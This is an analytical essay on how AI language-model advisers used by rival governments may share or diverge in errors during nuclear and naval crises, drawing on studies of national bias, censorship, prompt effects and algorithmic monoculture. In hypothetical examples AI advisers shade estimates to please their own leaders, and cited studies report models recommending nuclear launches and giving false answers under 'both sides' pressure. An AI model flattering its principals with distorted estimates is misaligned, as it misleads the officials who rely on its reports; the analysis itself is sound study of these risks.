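In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that even nuclear crises that ended peacefully have left little data. A system trained on other crises is therefore more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She adds that each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and that peacetime data differ from crisis data.

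In a January 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drew up policies on autonomous weapons, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" He expects AI to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis, and he worries that a good record in peacetime would lead people to trust it just before it failed. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, pointed out that a long-range missile arrives within half an hour, so faster analysis of its flight path would give a president more time to think. Both could be right, because missile tests provide data on flight paths but not on why a rival would launch a nuclear attack.

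Scharre and Messmer mainly discussed warning systems, and their argument applies differently to language models. A language model's training data includes a great deal of writing about nuclear war, including doctrine, academic theory and novels, but none of it describes an actual nuclear exchange. The model will therefore base its answer on what people have imagined. Rivals' models may give the same answer if they were trained on the same writing, though the three models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises behaved very differently.

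Scharre also said that AI cannot adapt to new conditions. That claim is too broad for language models, since the five models in the Iran study forecast a war that was not in their training data more accurately than a constant forecast of 50% would have. But that war had much in common with earlier ones, so the result is little evidence of how models would perform in a nuclear exchange.

People have no experience of nuclear exchanges either. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet missile warning of 1983 because it showed only five missiles and came from a new, unproven system. His story probably appears many times in the training data of today's models. If the models advising two rival states both relied on it, both might mistake a small but real attack for a false alarm.

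### Three hundred stalled ships

A hypothetical crisis shows how AI advisers might fail together or disagree. States A and B face each other across a narrow strait. One morning, 300 unmanned cargo ships belonging to one company stop in the strait and block it. A faulty software update has disabled them, and the company will have them moving again in two days, but neither government knows this.

The company launched its fleet last year, after both governments' models had reached their training cutoffs. Without a search, either adviser might answer that no such fleet exists, much as ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured. Both staffs have set their systems to search every time, so both advisers receive the company's website, ship-tracking data and the morning's news. But a search can't supply a record of how long such a blockage lasts, because nothing like it has happened before.

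Each staff asks its model how likely the strait is to reopen within three days if its government does nothing. Suppose both models compare the stalled ships to a naval blockade. Blockades often last for weeks, so both models estimate a 10% chance. Both estimates are far too low, and both navies prepare to tow the ships away.

Now suppose that A's adviser still compares the event to a blockade and answers 10%, but B's adviser compares it to an airline's computer failure, which engineers usually fix within days, and answers 80%. A sends warships to clear the strait. Officials in B expect the strait to reopen without help, so they see no innocent reason for A's warships. B's adviser is right about the cargo ships, but its answer may lead B to misjudge A's intentions.

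A's staff sees the same 10% whether or not B's adviser agrees, so it can't tell which is true. But it can ask its own adviser which past event the forecast relies on and request another forecast based on a different event. If the forecast changes from 10% to 80%, the first number came from the choice of event, and the staff should give it little weight.

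## What makes the advice that rival governments receive differ?

The advice rival governments receive can differ because of the text a developer collects, how it trains the model, the material a government adds later, or what officials do with the answer. Some of these influences change which facts the advice gets wrong, while others change only its tone, such as how warmly it describes a political leader.

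Governments whose advisers disagree can be better or worse informed than if the advisers agreed. Suppose a third country has 100 missiles, and both advisers estimate 60 because they learned from the same public reports. If State A obtains a good satellite count, its adviser may raise its estimate to 95, so the advisers now disagree and A is better informed. If instead each adviser shifts its estimate to please its own leaders, A's adviser might say 20 because A's leaders want to hear that the country is weak, and B's might say 150 because B's leaders want to hear that it is strong. The advisers then disagree even more, and both estimates are further from the truth than 60 was.

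### National data and language

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The researchers checked that the descriptions broadly matched Wikipedia, so these differences are mostly in tone.

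Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive causes, and Alibaba's Qwen was friendlier than Baidu's model to supporters of the United States and Europe. A government that buys only domestic models can therefore still change the tone of its advice by switching suppliers.

The same model can answer differently depending on the language of the prompt. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three American models rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements were pro-Russian, such as the claim that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and half were pro-Ukrainian. On a scale from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian), the models averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in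 Mandarin. Their ratings favoured Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. All three models shifted in broadly similar ways between languages. Most of the statements concerned blame and legitimacy, on which a model can be biased without getting a fact wrong.

State-controlled media may explain some of the differences. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the Chinese part of an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites. Widely used commercial models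 could also complete distinctive phrases from the articles, which suggests that their training data included them.

Chinese state text has probably reached American models as well as Chinese ones. The models that rivals consult can also share gaps in their training data. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that most training text comes from English-language sources, and that a major news database contains little local reporting in languages such as Tigrinya and Burmese. Two rivals asking about a war in Ethiopia or Myanmar could both miss what local reporters knew, whatever language their staffs use.

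### Post-training under state rules

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers must also register many services before opening them to the public. By November 2025, they had registered 611, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

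Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. On the same Chinese-language questions, the Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers 8% to 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like this is more dangerous to a government's staff than a refusal, because a refusal shows them that something is missing.

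The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Asking in English reduced refusals somewhat, but the developer's country mattered more than the language. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove the Chinese rules caused the differences. They class topics on which China censors only certain viewpoints, such as Taiwan, as less sensitive, so Chinese models may refuse fewer questions about a Taiwan crisis than about dissidents.

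The registration requirement covers services for the public, so an internal military system may be exempt. But a military system built from a public model will probably inherit that model's refusals and false answers.

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring US agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not apply to the models that matter most in a crisis. There is little public evidence that it has changed any model's answers about foreign countries.

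Developers may also give models a national preference during post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training. They presented the models with invented disputes, such as a country shooting down a foreign military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was nearly neutral between China and other countries before post-training, but favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

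All three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it. If the direction of each shift were random, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight, although a test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence against chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. These results concern judgements about who was right and don't show that the models got facts wrong.

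*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found no such national split. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the target. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. But swapping the American and Chinese sides changed average refusal rates by only 1.7 percentage points at most. Both results could be right, because *PowerBench* measured willingness to help, not how models judge a dispute. Even so, a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict whose side it will take.

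### Training on national doctrine

A military can train a model further on its own manuals, plans and past assessments. No public study has tested how this affects the model's advice in a crisis, but Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese news. They further trained Llama 2, an American model with 13 billion parameters, on articles that the Chinese state had scripted. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

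When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no and cited China's "people's democracy". Further training on a small amount of text can therefore change a model's conclusions as well as its tone.

This result also complicates Bladon and Bent's claim that national bias comes from post-training. Waight and colleagues added the Chinese articles before a standard round of post-training in English, and the effect survived. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their models may have had preferences before post-training that a multiple-choice test didn't reveal. The bias probably comes from both post-training and earlier training.

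Doctrine could lead two advisers to interpret the same fact differently. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that AI is likely to amplify existing differences between Russian and Western ideas of deterrence. In her account, Russian thinking gives more weight to coercive signals and early escalation. Suppose Russia puts some nuclear forces on alert. An adviser trained on Russian doctrine might call this a routine warning, while one trained on Western doctrine might call it preparation for an attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she doesn't test any AI system.

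### Secret intelligence

The documents that staff give an AI adviser can directly change the factual errors it makes. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama 2 forecast conflict trends and deaths with and without outside evidence. Both models forecast significantly better with the evidence, and Llama 2 came close to GPT-4 in some cases. The benefit varied by country, partly because some of the articles provided were less useful. The experiment used old models and public documents, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of secret files.

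Rival governments hold different secrets, so their advisers' errors should be less correlated than those of models that read the same news. But a lower correlation doesn't mean that either government is better informed. Suppose each adviser's error has one part that it shares with the rival's adviser and another part of its own, and that the parts are independent. Then

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + own variance).

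If the advisers' errors have a shared variance of 3 and each adviser's own variance is 1, the correlation between their errors is 0.75. If good intelligence cuts the shared variance to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the total variance of each adviser's error drops from 4 to 2. If unreliable informants instead raise each adviser's own variance to 3, the correlation also drops to 0.5, but the total variance rises from 4 to 6, so both governments receive less accurate advice.

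### Instructions and assigned roles

The language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise the only nuclear power in a board game. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the model's side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but never when it was in Japanese.

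Touchent then kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to do all analysis in a particular language. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The facts of the game were the same each time, so the instruction changed the model's preference. Two staffs using the same model could therefore get opposite recommendations because of one sentence in their instructions.

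Other instructions can cause factual errors. According to *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), asking for "both sides" of a documented atrocity raised failure rates from 13–20% in most configurations to 87–100% in the five worst affected. In one test, the user asked Grok 4 to present the Srebrenica genocide as something scholars still debate. Almost all the models became less reliable under this kind of pressure, so two rivals that give similar instructions to different models could get the same error.

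A model's answer can also depend on who appears to be asking. In the CSIS tests of foreign-policy advice, models gave more escalatory advice to the United States than to China. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing a request to shift power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent instead of a person. A government that lets software query a model might therefore get less help than one whose officials type the questions.

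Staffs can also adjust how randomly a model chooses its words, but this does little to correct a shared mistake. Suppose two governments use models that each give the same wrong answer 80% of the time. Both governments will receive that answer in 64% of paired runs (0.8 × 0.8). Tieman and Markou collected five randomly sampled answers to each test question, and pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than expected by chance.

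### Versions and upgrade dates

Two governments that use the same model family may still use different versions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, so refusal rates on this material differed more between the two OpenAI versions than between the two languages used with DeepSeek.

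An old version may also predate a government's rules. The ChatGLM model that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far fewer questions than the other Chinese models. Its origins in academic research could also explain this.

An upgrade usually also brings a later knowledge cutoff, so it can remove factual errors as well as change how often a model refuses. Once both governments use the same version, their advice no longer differs for this reason.

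### How far staffs defer to machines

An adviser's error matters only if someone acts on it. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The players were more confident in human sources of advice than in machine ones. If real officials behave like this, they will correct or ignore some machine errors, but they may also dismiss good warnings.

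The exercise is weak evidence about current staffs. Wehsener and colleagues published their results in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, and called for further research into how large the difference in confidence was. They also left open whether the players would have trusted AI more if they had been more familiar with it. Many more military staff now use language models, so current officials may respond differently. Responses also varied in the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, where one analyst passed on the chatbot's claim and other officials later checked it.

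Staffs can also introduce errors by choosing which answers to pass on. Suppose a model gives the answer that a leader wants to hear in 30% of runs. An aide who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), and can show the leader only that one. Two rivals could each get the answer they prefer from the same model this way, even if the model isn't biased towards either side.

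### Bans and national models

China and the United States have each tried to keep out the other's models. China began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, and a defence law signed that December ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

These bans don't remove what the models have in common. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama despite the block on ChatGPT, and a ban on DeepSeek doesn't remove Chinese state articles from the web pages that American developers use to train their models.

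National models have the same limitation. Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments may want home-grown models that better reflect local views. But Vikhr Nemo, one of the Russian models in their study, is a modified version of a model that the French company Mistral built with Nvidia. A Russian agency using it would still get many of the original model's errors, even though the supplier is Russian.

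Models with no known common ancestor can also give similar advice. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2, France's Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched nuclear weapons in 83% to 100% of runs in every scenario and language. The game strongly rewarded launching, so the similarity may be a common response to its rules. Still, a government that switched between these models would have received almost the same recommendation.

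Tieman and Markou argue that anyone comparing AI systems should look at the whole configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. By that standard, a ban on foreign models changes only one component. Two rivals might still give their separate models the same news reports and similar instructions.

### Which influences have the most evidence?

The table ranks the influences from best to least supported by evidence. The order is a judgement, because the studies measure different things.

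| Influence | What it mainly changes | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National data and language | Tone and strength of opinion | Few tests of factual errors |
| Post-training, including state rules | Side-taking, refusals and some facts on sensitive topics | Does not isolate the effect of the rules |
| Instructions and assigned role | Recommendations and sometimes facts | Mostly artificial tests |
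| Version and upgrade date | Knowledge of recent events, refusals | Few direct comparisons |
| Documents supplied at the time of use | Factual errors | Public documents and old models |
| Training on national doctrine | Interpretation of events | Tests used news, not doctrine |
| Staff who select or ignore answers | Which errors reach a leader | One exercise that did not measure the size of the effect |

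Secret intelligence probably changes an adviser's factual errors more than language does, but researchers know little about its effect because governments rarely let outsiders test it. The best-supported differences are mostly in tone, so two governments could read accounts of a crisis that sound very different but contain the same factual mistake.

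## When do shared errors cancel out, and when do they compound?

If two governments' AI advisers make the same mistake, the governments may end up worse or better off than if the mistakes had been separate. The closest theory is about firms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can each switch to a more accurate source of advice and both get worse results.

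### Two firms and one algorithm

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but unknown to them. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

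Suppose there are three candidates: Anna, who is worth 200 to a firm, Ben, who is worth 100, and Carl, who is worth nothing. An evaluator ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts Anna last. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 5% of the time.

If the firms use their own evaluators, both miss Anna only when both evaluators overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the algorithm, a single mistake by the algorithm makes both firms miss her, which happens 5% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

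| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 146 | 141.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 156.5 | 145 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They get 145 each, but would have got 146 each if both had used their own evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is a "preference for the first position". When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people at the top, the top person on either list must still be worth more, on average, than the second person on that list. The firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. The second condition is a "preference for weaker competition". The firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate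 ranking, because that ranking is more likely to leave a good candidate available.

According to the theorem, for any level of human accuracy, there is a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, but the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used evaluators. Suppose the algorithm is at first exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. The firm would prefer a nearly perfect algorithm, so as the algorithm gradually improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm with an evaluator does better when its rival also uses an evaluator than when its rival uses the algorithm. So when the two options are equally good for the firm, both firms would gain if both went back to evaluators. A slightly more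 accurate algorithm is then the better choice for each firm, even though both would still do better if both used evaluators.

### How large is the loss?

The loss can be very small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example in which the firms lose about 4%, and another, with three firms, in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions don't always hold either. Under one standard model of how people rank things, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

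*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) shows that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would give. This holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources are systematically biased, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value. The guarantee therefore gives governments little reassurance, because a war can leave both sides worse off.

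Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the dangers of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that people's errors aren't independent either, because they share a culture, biases and information. They also point out that one algorithm could combine many independent estimates. In their simulations of hiring, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates did best, firms with separate estimates came close behind, and firms that shared a single estimate did somewhat worse.

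Rival governments won't pool their secret estimates, but each could average the answers of several commercial models. This would improve accuracy and probably make the two governments' errors more alike. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a variance of 3 and a part of its own with a variance of 1, so any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.75. If each government averages four models, with none in common, the variance of the shared part stays at 3 and that of the other part falls to 0.25. The variance of each government's error then falls from 4 to 3.25, but the correlation between the two governments' errors rises from 0.75 to 0.92.

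### From firms to hostile states

Two parts of the hiring model apply fairly well to governments. A government has reason to adopt a more accurate adviser whatever its rival does, and it usually can't find out what the rival uses. Both governments also lose independent judgment when they rely on the same foundation model. In the hiring example, one evaluator often noticed Anna when the other had overlooked her. Similarly, when two governments use separate sources, one may notice what the other missed.

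Firms hire from a common pool of candidates, so when one firm hires Anna, the other can't. But one government's correct estimate of an army's size doesn't prevent another government from making the same estimate. Both of the theorem's conditions concern what the first firm leaves for the second, so they have no direct equivalent here. The second condition may even be reversed, because a firm gains when its competitor judges badly, while a government whose rival judges badly may find itself in a war that neither wanted.

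Kleinberg and Raghavan also measure success by adding the two firms' results together. Hostile governments don't value each other's success this way, and a sum would count a lopsided victory as a success if the winner gained more than the loser lost. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that rivals lose by sharing a model. It does show that two governments can each get a more accurate adviser and still be worse off together, depending on how their errors combine.

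### One mistake or two

Suppose each government's adviser gives a wrong answer in 10% of crises. The correlation between their errors doesn't change that 10%, but it does change how often the two are wrong together. If p is the error rate and r is the correlation,

chance that both err = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

chance that at least one errs = 2p − chance that both err.

| Correlation | Both err | Exactly one errs | At least one errs |
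|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Correlation makes it more likely that both states err together and less likely that only one does. It therefore lowers the risk of disaster when one state's mistake is enough to cause it, and raises the risk when both states have to err.

Most crises fall somewhere in between, and a little algebra gives a more general rule. If a lone error does an amount of harm L and a joint error does an amount J, then

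expected harm = 2pL + (J − 2L) × chance that both err.

Correlation raises the expected harm if a joint error is more than twice as bad as an error by one state alone, and lowers it if it is less than twice as bad. For example, if the United States mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for weapons components, the harm would be smaller if Beijing made the same mistake and let the Americans board.

The rule compares equally accurate advisers, but a government that adopts a new model usually hopes to become more accurate. Suppose two governments' human analysts each err 20% of the time, independently, and both governments replace them with the same model, which errs 5% of the time. The chance that at least one government is wrong falls from 36% to 5%, but the chance that both are wrong rises from 4% to 5%, similar to how the firms became slightly more likely to miss Anna.

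This small rise depends on the analysts' errors being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for people. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, both governments would have been wrong at the same time in 12% of cases, and the shared model would reduce the danger in both kinds of crisis. Researchers would need to know how often the two countries' analysts were already wrong together before blaming a shared model for joint errors.

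### A false alarm

States A and B have missiles aimed at each other. A third country's rocket breaks up after launch, and on radar the debris looks a little like incoming warheads. Each government's AI adviser has a 10% chance of reporting an attack. If each government would strike whenever its own adviser reports an attack, one error is enough to start a war. The risk of war is 19% if the errors are independent and 10% if they are fully correlated, so correlation makes both countries safer in this case.

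This benefit disappears if a single alarm usually does no harm. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 did not start a war, and a government that has seen no attack can use a hotline to reassure one that thinks it has. If both governments believe they are under attack, neither is in a position to calm the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lone alarm leads to war 20% of the time and a double alarm 80% of the time. The risk of war is then

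- 4.4% with independent errors (0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8)
- 6.2% at a correlation of 0.5
- 8% at a correlation of 1.

Correlation now nearly doubles the danger. Nobody knows the true percentages, which would also depend on whether each government believes it must attack first to survive. But the example shows that better safeguards against a single false alarm make correlated alarms a larger share of the remaining risk.

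### A standoff

Now suppose the two navies face each other in a narrow channel, and both fleets have orders to stay. Each government asks its adviser whether the other fleet will leave. The correct answer is no, and a government that hears it will withdraw its ships to avoid a collision, while a government told that the other fleet will leave keeps its ships in place.

If only A's adviser is wrong, B withdraws and A keeps the channel. A's adviser appears to have been right because B left, so A's staff may trust it more next time. The fleets collide only if both advisers are wrong. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, the risk of a collision is 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

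This is a user-favouring error, and two unrelated models with the same tendency could cause it as easily as one shared model. The opposite error is much safer. If both fleets have orders to leave when challenged, and both advisers wrongly predict that the other fleet will stay, both governments withdraw, so neither gets the channel but the ships don't collide.

The correlations here are only examples. Researchers have measured correlations between language models ranging from near zero to about 0.9, but none comes from a real crisis.

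### Can copies of one model choose differently?

A standoff can end peacefully if one side stays and the other leaves, which requires the two advisers to recommend different actions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models give different answers when that is the goal. It gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States 12 simple requests, such as naming a city or a colour. One group of people could give any valid answer. Another group earned a bonus for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The models received equivalent instructions without the bonus, and answered each question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two answers matched.

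| | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at giving the same answer when the goal was to match, but much worse at giving different answers when the goal was to differ. Pairs of different models were better at differing than copies were, but still worse than people. Results also varied widely by model. When the goal was to differ, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better, so newer models may well do better than these averages, which date from November 2025.

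The models matched even though they could produce other valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. In the original test, the models' written reasoning often included the correct conclusion that an obscure answer was best, but two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can easily find the same one. Telling the models that they were playing against a copy of themselves made no significant difference on average, though it did help the models that don't reason step by step.

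*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same pattern in games between copies of the same model. Identical reasoning helped when both players wanted to make the same choice, and hurt when they needed to make different choices and had no outside signal to distinguish the players.

### What this means for a standoff

These results suggest that two governments using the same model could struggle to end a standoff that requires them to act differently from each other. But people naming cities can easily avoid a match because there are thousands to choose from. In the channel, each government can only withdraw its fleet or stay, and two governments that decided by tossing coins would match half the time. The 3.5% match rate for people therefore isn't a realistic benchmark for human leaders in a crisis.

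Two models making the same choice can also turn out well. A standoff resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both swerve, nobody gets hurt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that both models gave way 77% of the time in scenarios of this type. That is mildly reassuring, although at least one model refused to give way the rest of the time.

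Similarity might even help if the players know about it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate, and analysed a game of Chicken in which a driver scores 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for the reverse, 0 if both swerve and −10 for a crash. Each driver gives some weight, b, to the possibility that the other will make the same choice. Solving for the equilibrium gives

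chance of swerving = (9 + 11b) / (10 + 10b).

Raising b from 0 to 0.5 increases how often each driver swerves from 90% to about 97% and reduces crashes from 1% of games to about 0.1%. A driver who expects the other to copy its choice has good reason to swerve. Rival governments would seldom have this advantage, since neither is likely to know which model the other consults, and a claim to use the same one could be a trick.

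Unlike two copies naming a city, real states also differ in their circumstances. One fleet may have arrived first, or one country may have much more at stake. If both advisers apply the same rule, such as letting the fleet already in the channel stay, they will recommend different actions and the standoff will end. A shared model could then help the two governments, much as a traffic light helps two drivers. User-favouring errors would remove this benefit too, because each adviser would skew the rule towards its own side.

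Real crises also give governments time to watch each other. Payne had both sides move simultaneously in his simulated nuclear crises because taking turns would have removed the uncertainty about the rival's next move. In the channel, a government that sees the other fleet drop anchor can correct its adviser's forecast before the ships get too close. The 10% risk at full correlation is therefore an upper limit for a slow standoff, but it may be closer to the actual risk in one that lasts minutes.

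### Would rivals choose different models?

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives a reason to expect competitors to move away from a shared model. Raghavan compares competition to Scattergories, a word game in which a player scores only for a valid answer that nobody else gives. A player who sees an opponent using ChatGPT would do well to use another chatbot. In his theory, stronger competition makes players' answers more varied, though less varied than would be best for the group. In his experiments, switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did.

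Governments in a standoff have less incentive to differ than Scattergories players, who both gain when their answers differ. Each government wants advice that differs from its rival's only if its own side gets to stay, so neither has much reason to look for a model whose advice is to leave. The two might still choose different models for other reasons, such as secrecy or a ban on foreign suppliers. If they want different advice from the same model, Raghavan's result suggests that rewording their instructions will have little effect, although some experiments with crisis games have found large effects from a single instruction.

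### When advice changes the crisis

So far each adviser has made a single forecast that hasn't affected events. In a real crisis, governments act on forecasts, and their rivals see what they do. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), by the strategic studies scholar James Johnson, argues that AI-generated scenarios can start a feedback loop. One government's model predicts an attack, so it raises its alert level. The rival's model treats the alert as preparation for an attack, so the rival mobilises. The first model then treats the mobilisation as confirmation of the attack it predicted.

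Johnson illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes, and US forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91% chance of an American strike. China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95%.

Two states' advisers can make linked errors even if they share no model, data or ancestor model. Suppose one adviser wrongly forecasts an attack and its government puts forces on alert. The alert is real, so even a good adviser on the other side should take it into account. Both governments could then end up expecting an attack.

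Similar advisers could still make the loop stronger. Suppose that a mistake raises A's alert level by 10 points, and that each government responds to a rise in the other's level by raising its own by some multiple of that rise. If A's multiple is 0.5 and B's is 1.2, A's weaker response is enough to stop the escalation. Each full round is 0.6 times as large as the last (0.5 × 1.2), and A's total rise levels off at 25 points. But if both governments consult a model that overreacts, and both multiples are 1.2, each round is 1.44 times as large as the last and the alert levels keep rising.

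The evidence for such loops is thin. Johnson wrote his scenarios with help from language models, including ChatGPT, and presents them as a way to explore risks, not as predictions. He also draws on research into automation bias, past intelligence failures and simulations in which models escalated conflicts. None of this shows two governments' AI advisers driving each other's forecasts in a real crisis. He also cites a 2024 wargame about Taiwan in which leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the AI's reasoning. Such delays could interrupt a loop, though Johnson worries that hesitation might also raise tensions.

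*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) offers some evidence about what happens when events respond to the models' choices. In its simulated markets, language models chose freight carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings changed in response. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. In a crisis, hotlines and agreed inspections could give both governments new information after a shared mistake, as prices did for the shippers, but only if the crisis lasts long enough for someone to use them.

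## Would a shared estimate of relative power prevent war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two governments disagree about their relative power. A government won't accept less in negotiations than it expects to gain by fighting. If both governments expect to gain a lot, no deal may satisfy them both. If Blainey is right, a common AI adviser could help keep the peace even when it is wrong, as long as it leads both governments to overestimate the same side. If it leads each government to overestimate its own power, it could make war more likely.

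Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. It applies when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to more than 100%. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) points out that the two sides don't both have to think they will probably win. If a weak state puts its chance at 30% and its rival puts its own at 95%, the total is 125%, and the weak state may refuse terms that the stronger one considers generous.

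### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight at all, since war destroys things that they could have divided peacefully. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), set out the standard version of his argument. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and both pay the costs of the war, so

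value of war to A = A's chance of winning − A's costs

value of war to B = B's chance of winning − B's costs.

The two states' chances of winning add up to 1. Both would lose something by fighting, so their expected values from war add up to less than 1, and some division of the territory is always better for both than war. The set of such divisions is the bargaining range. If state A's chance of winning is 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both prefer peace whenever A receives between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory.

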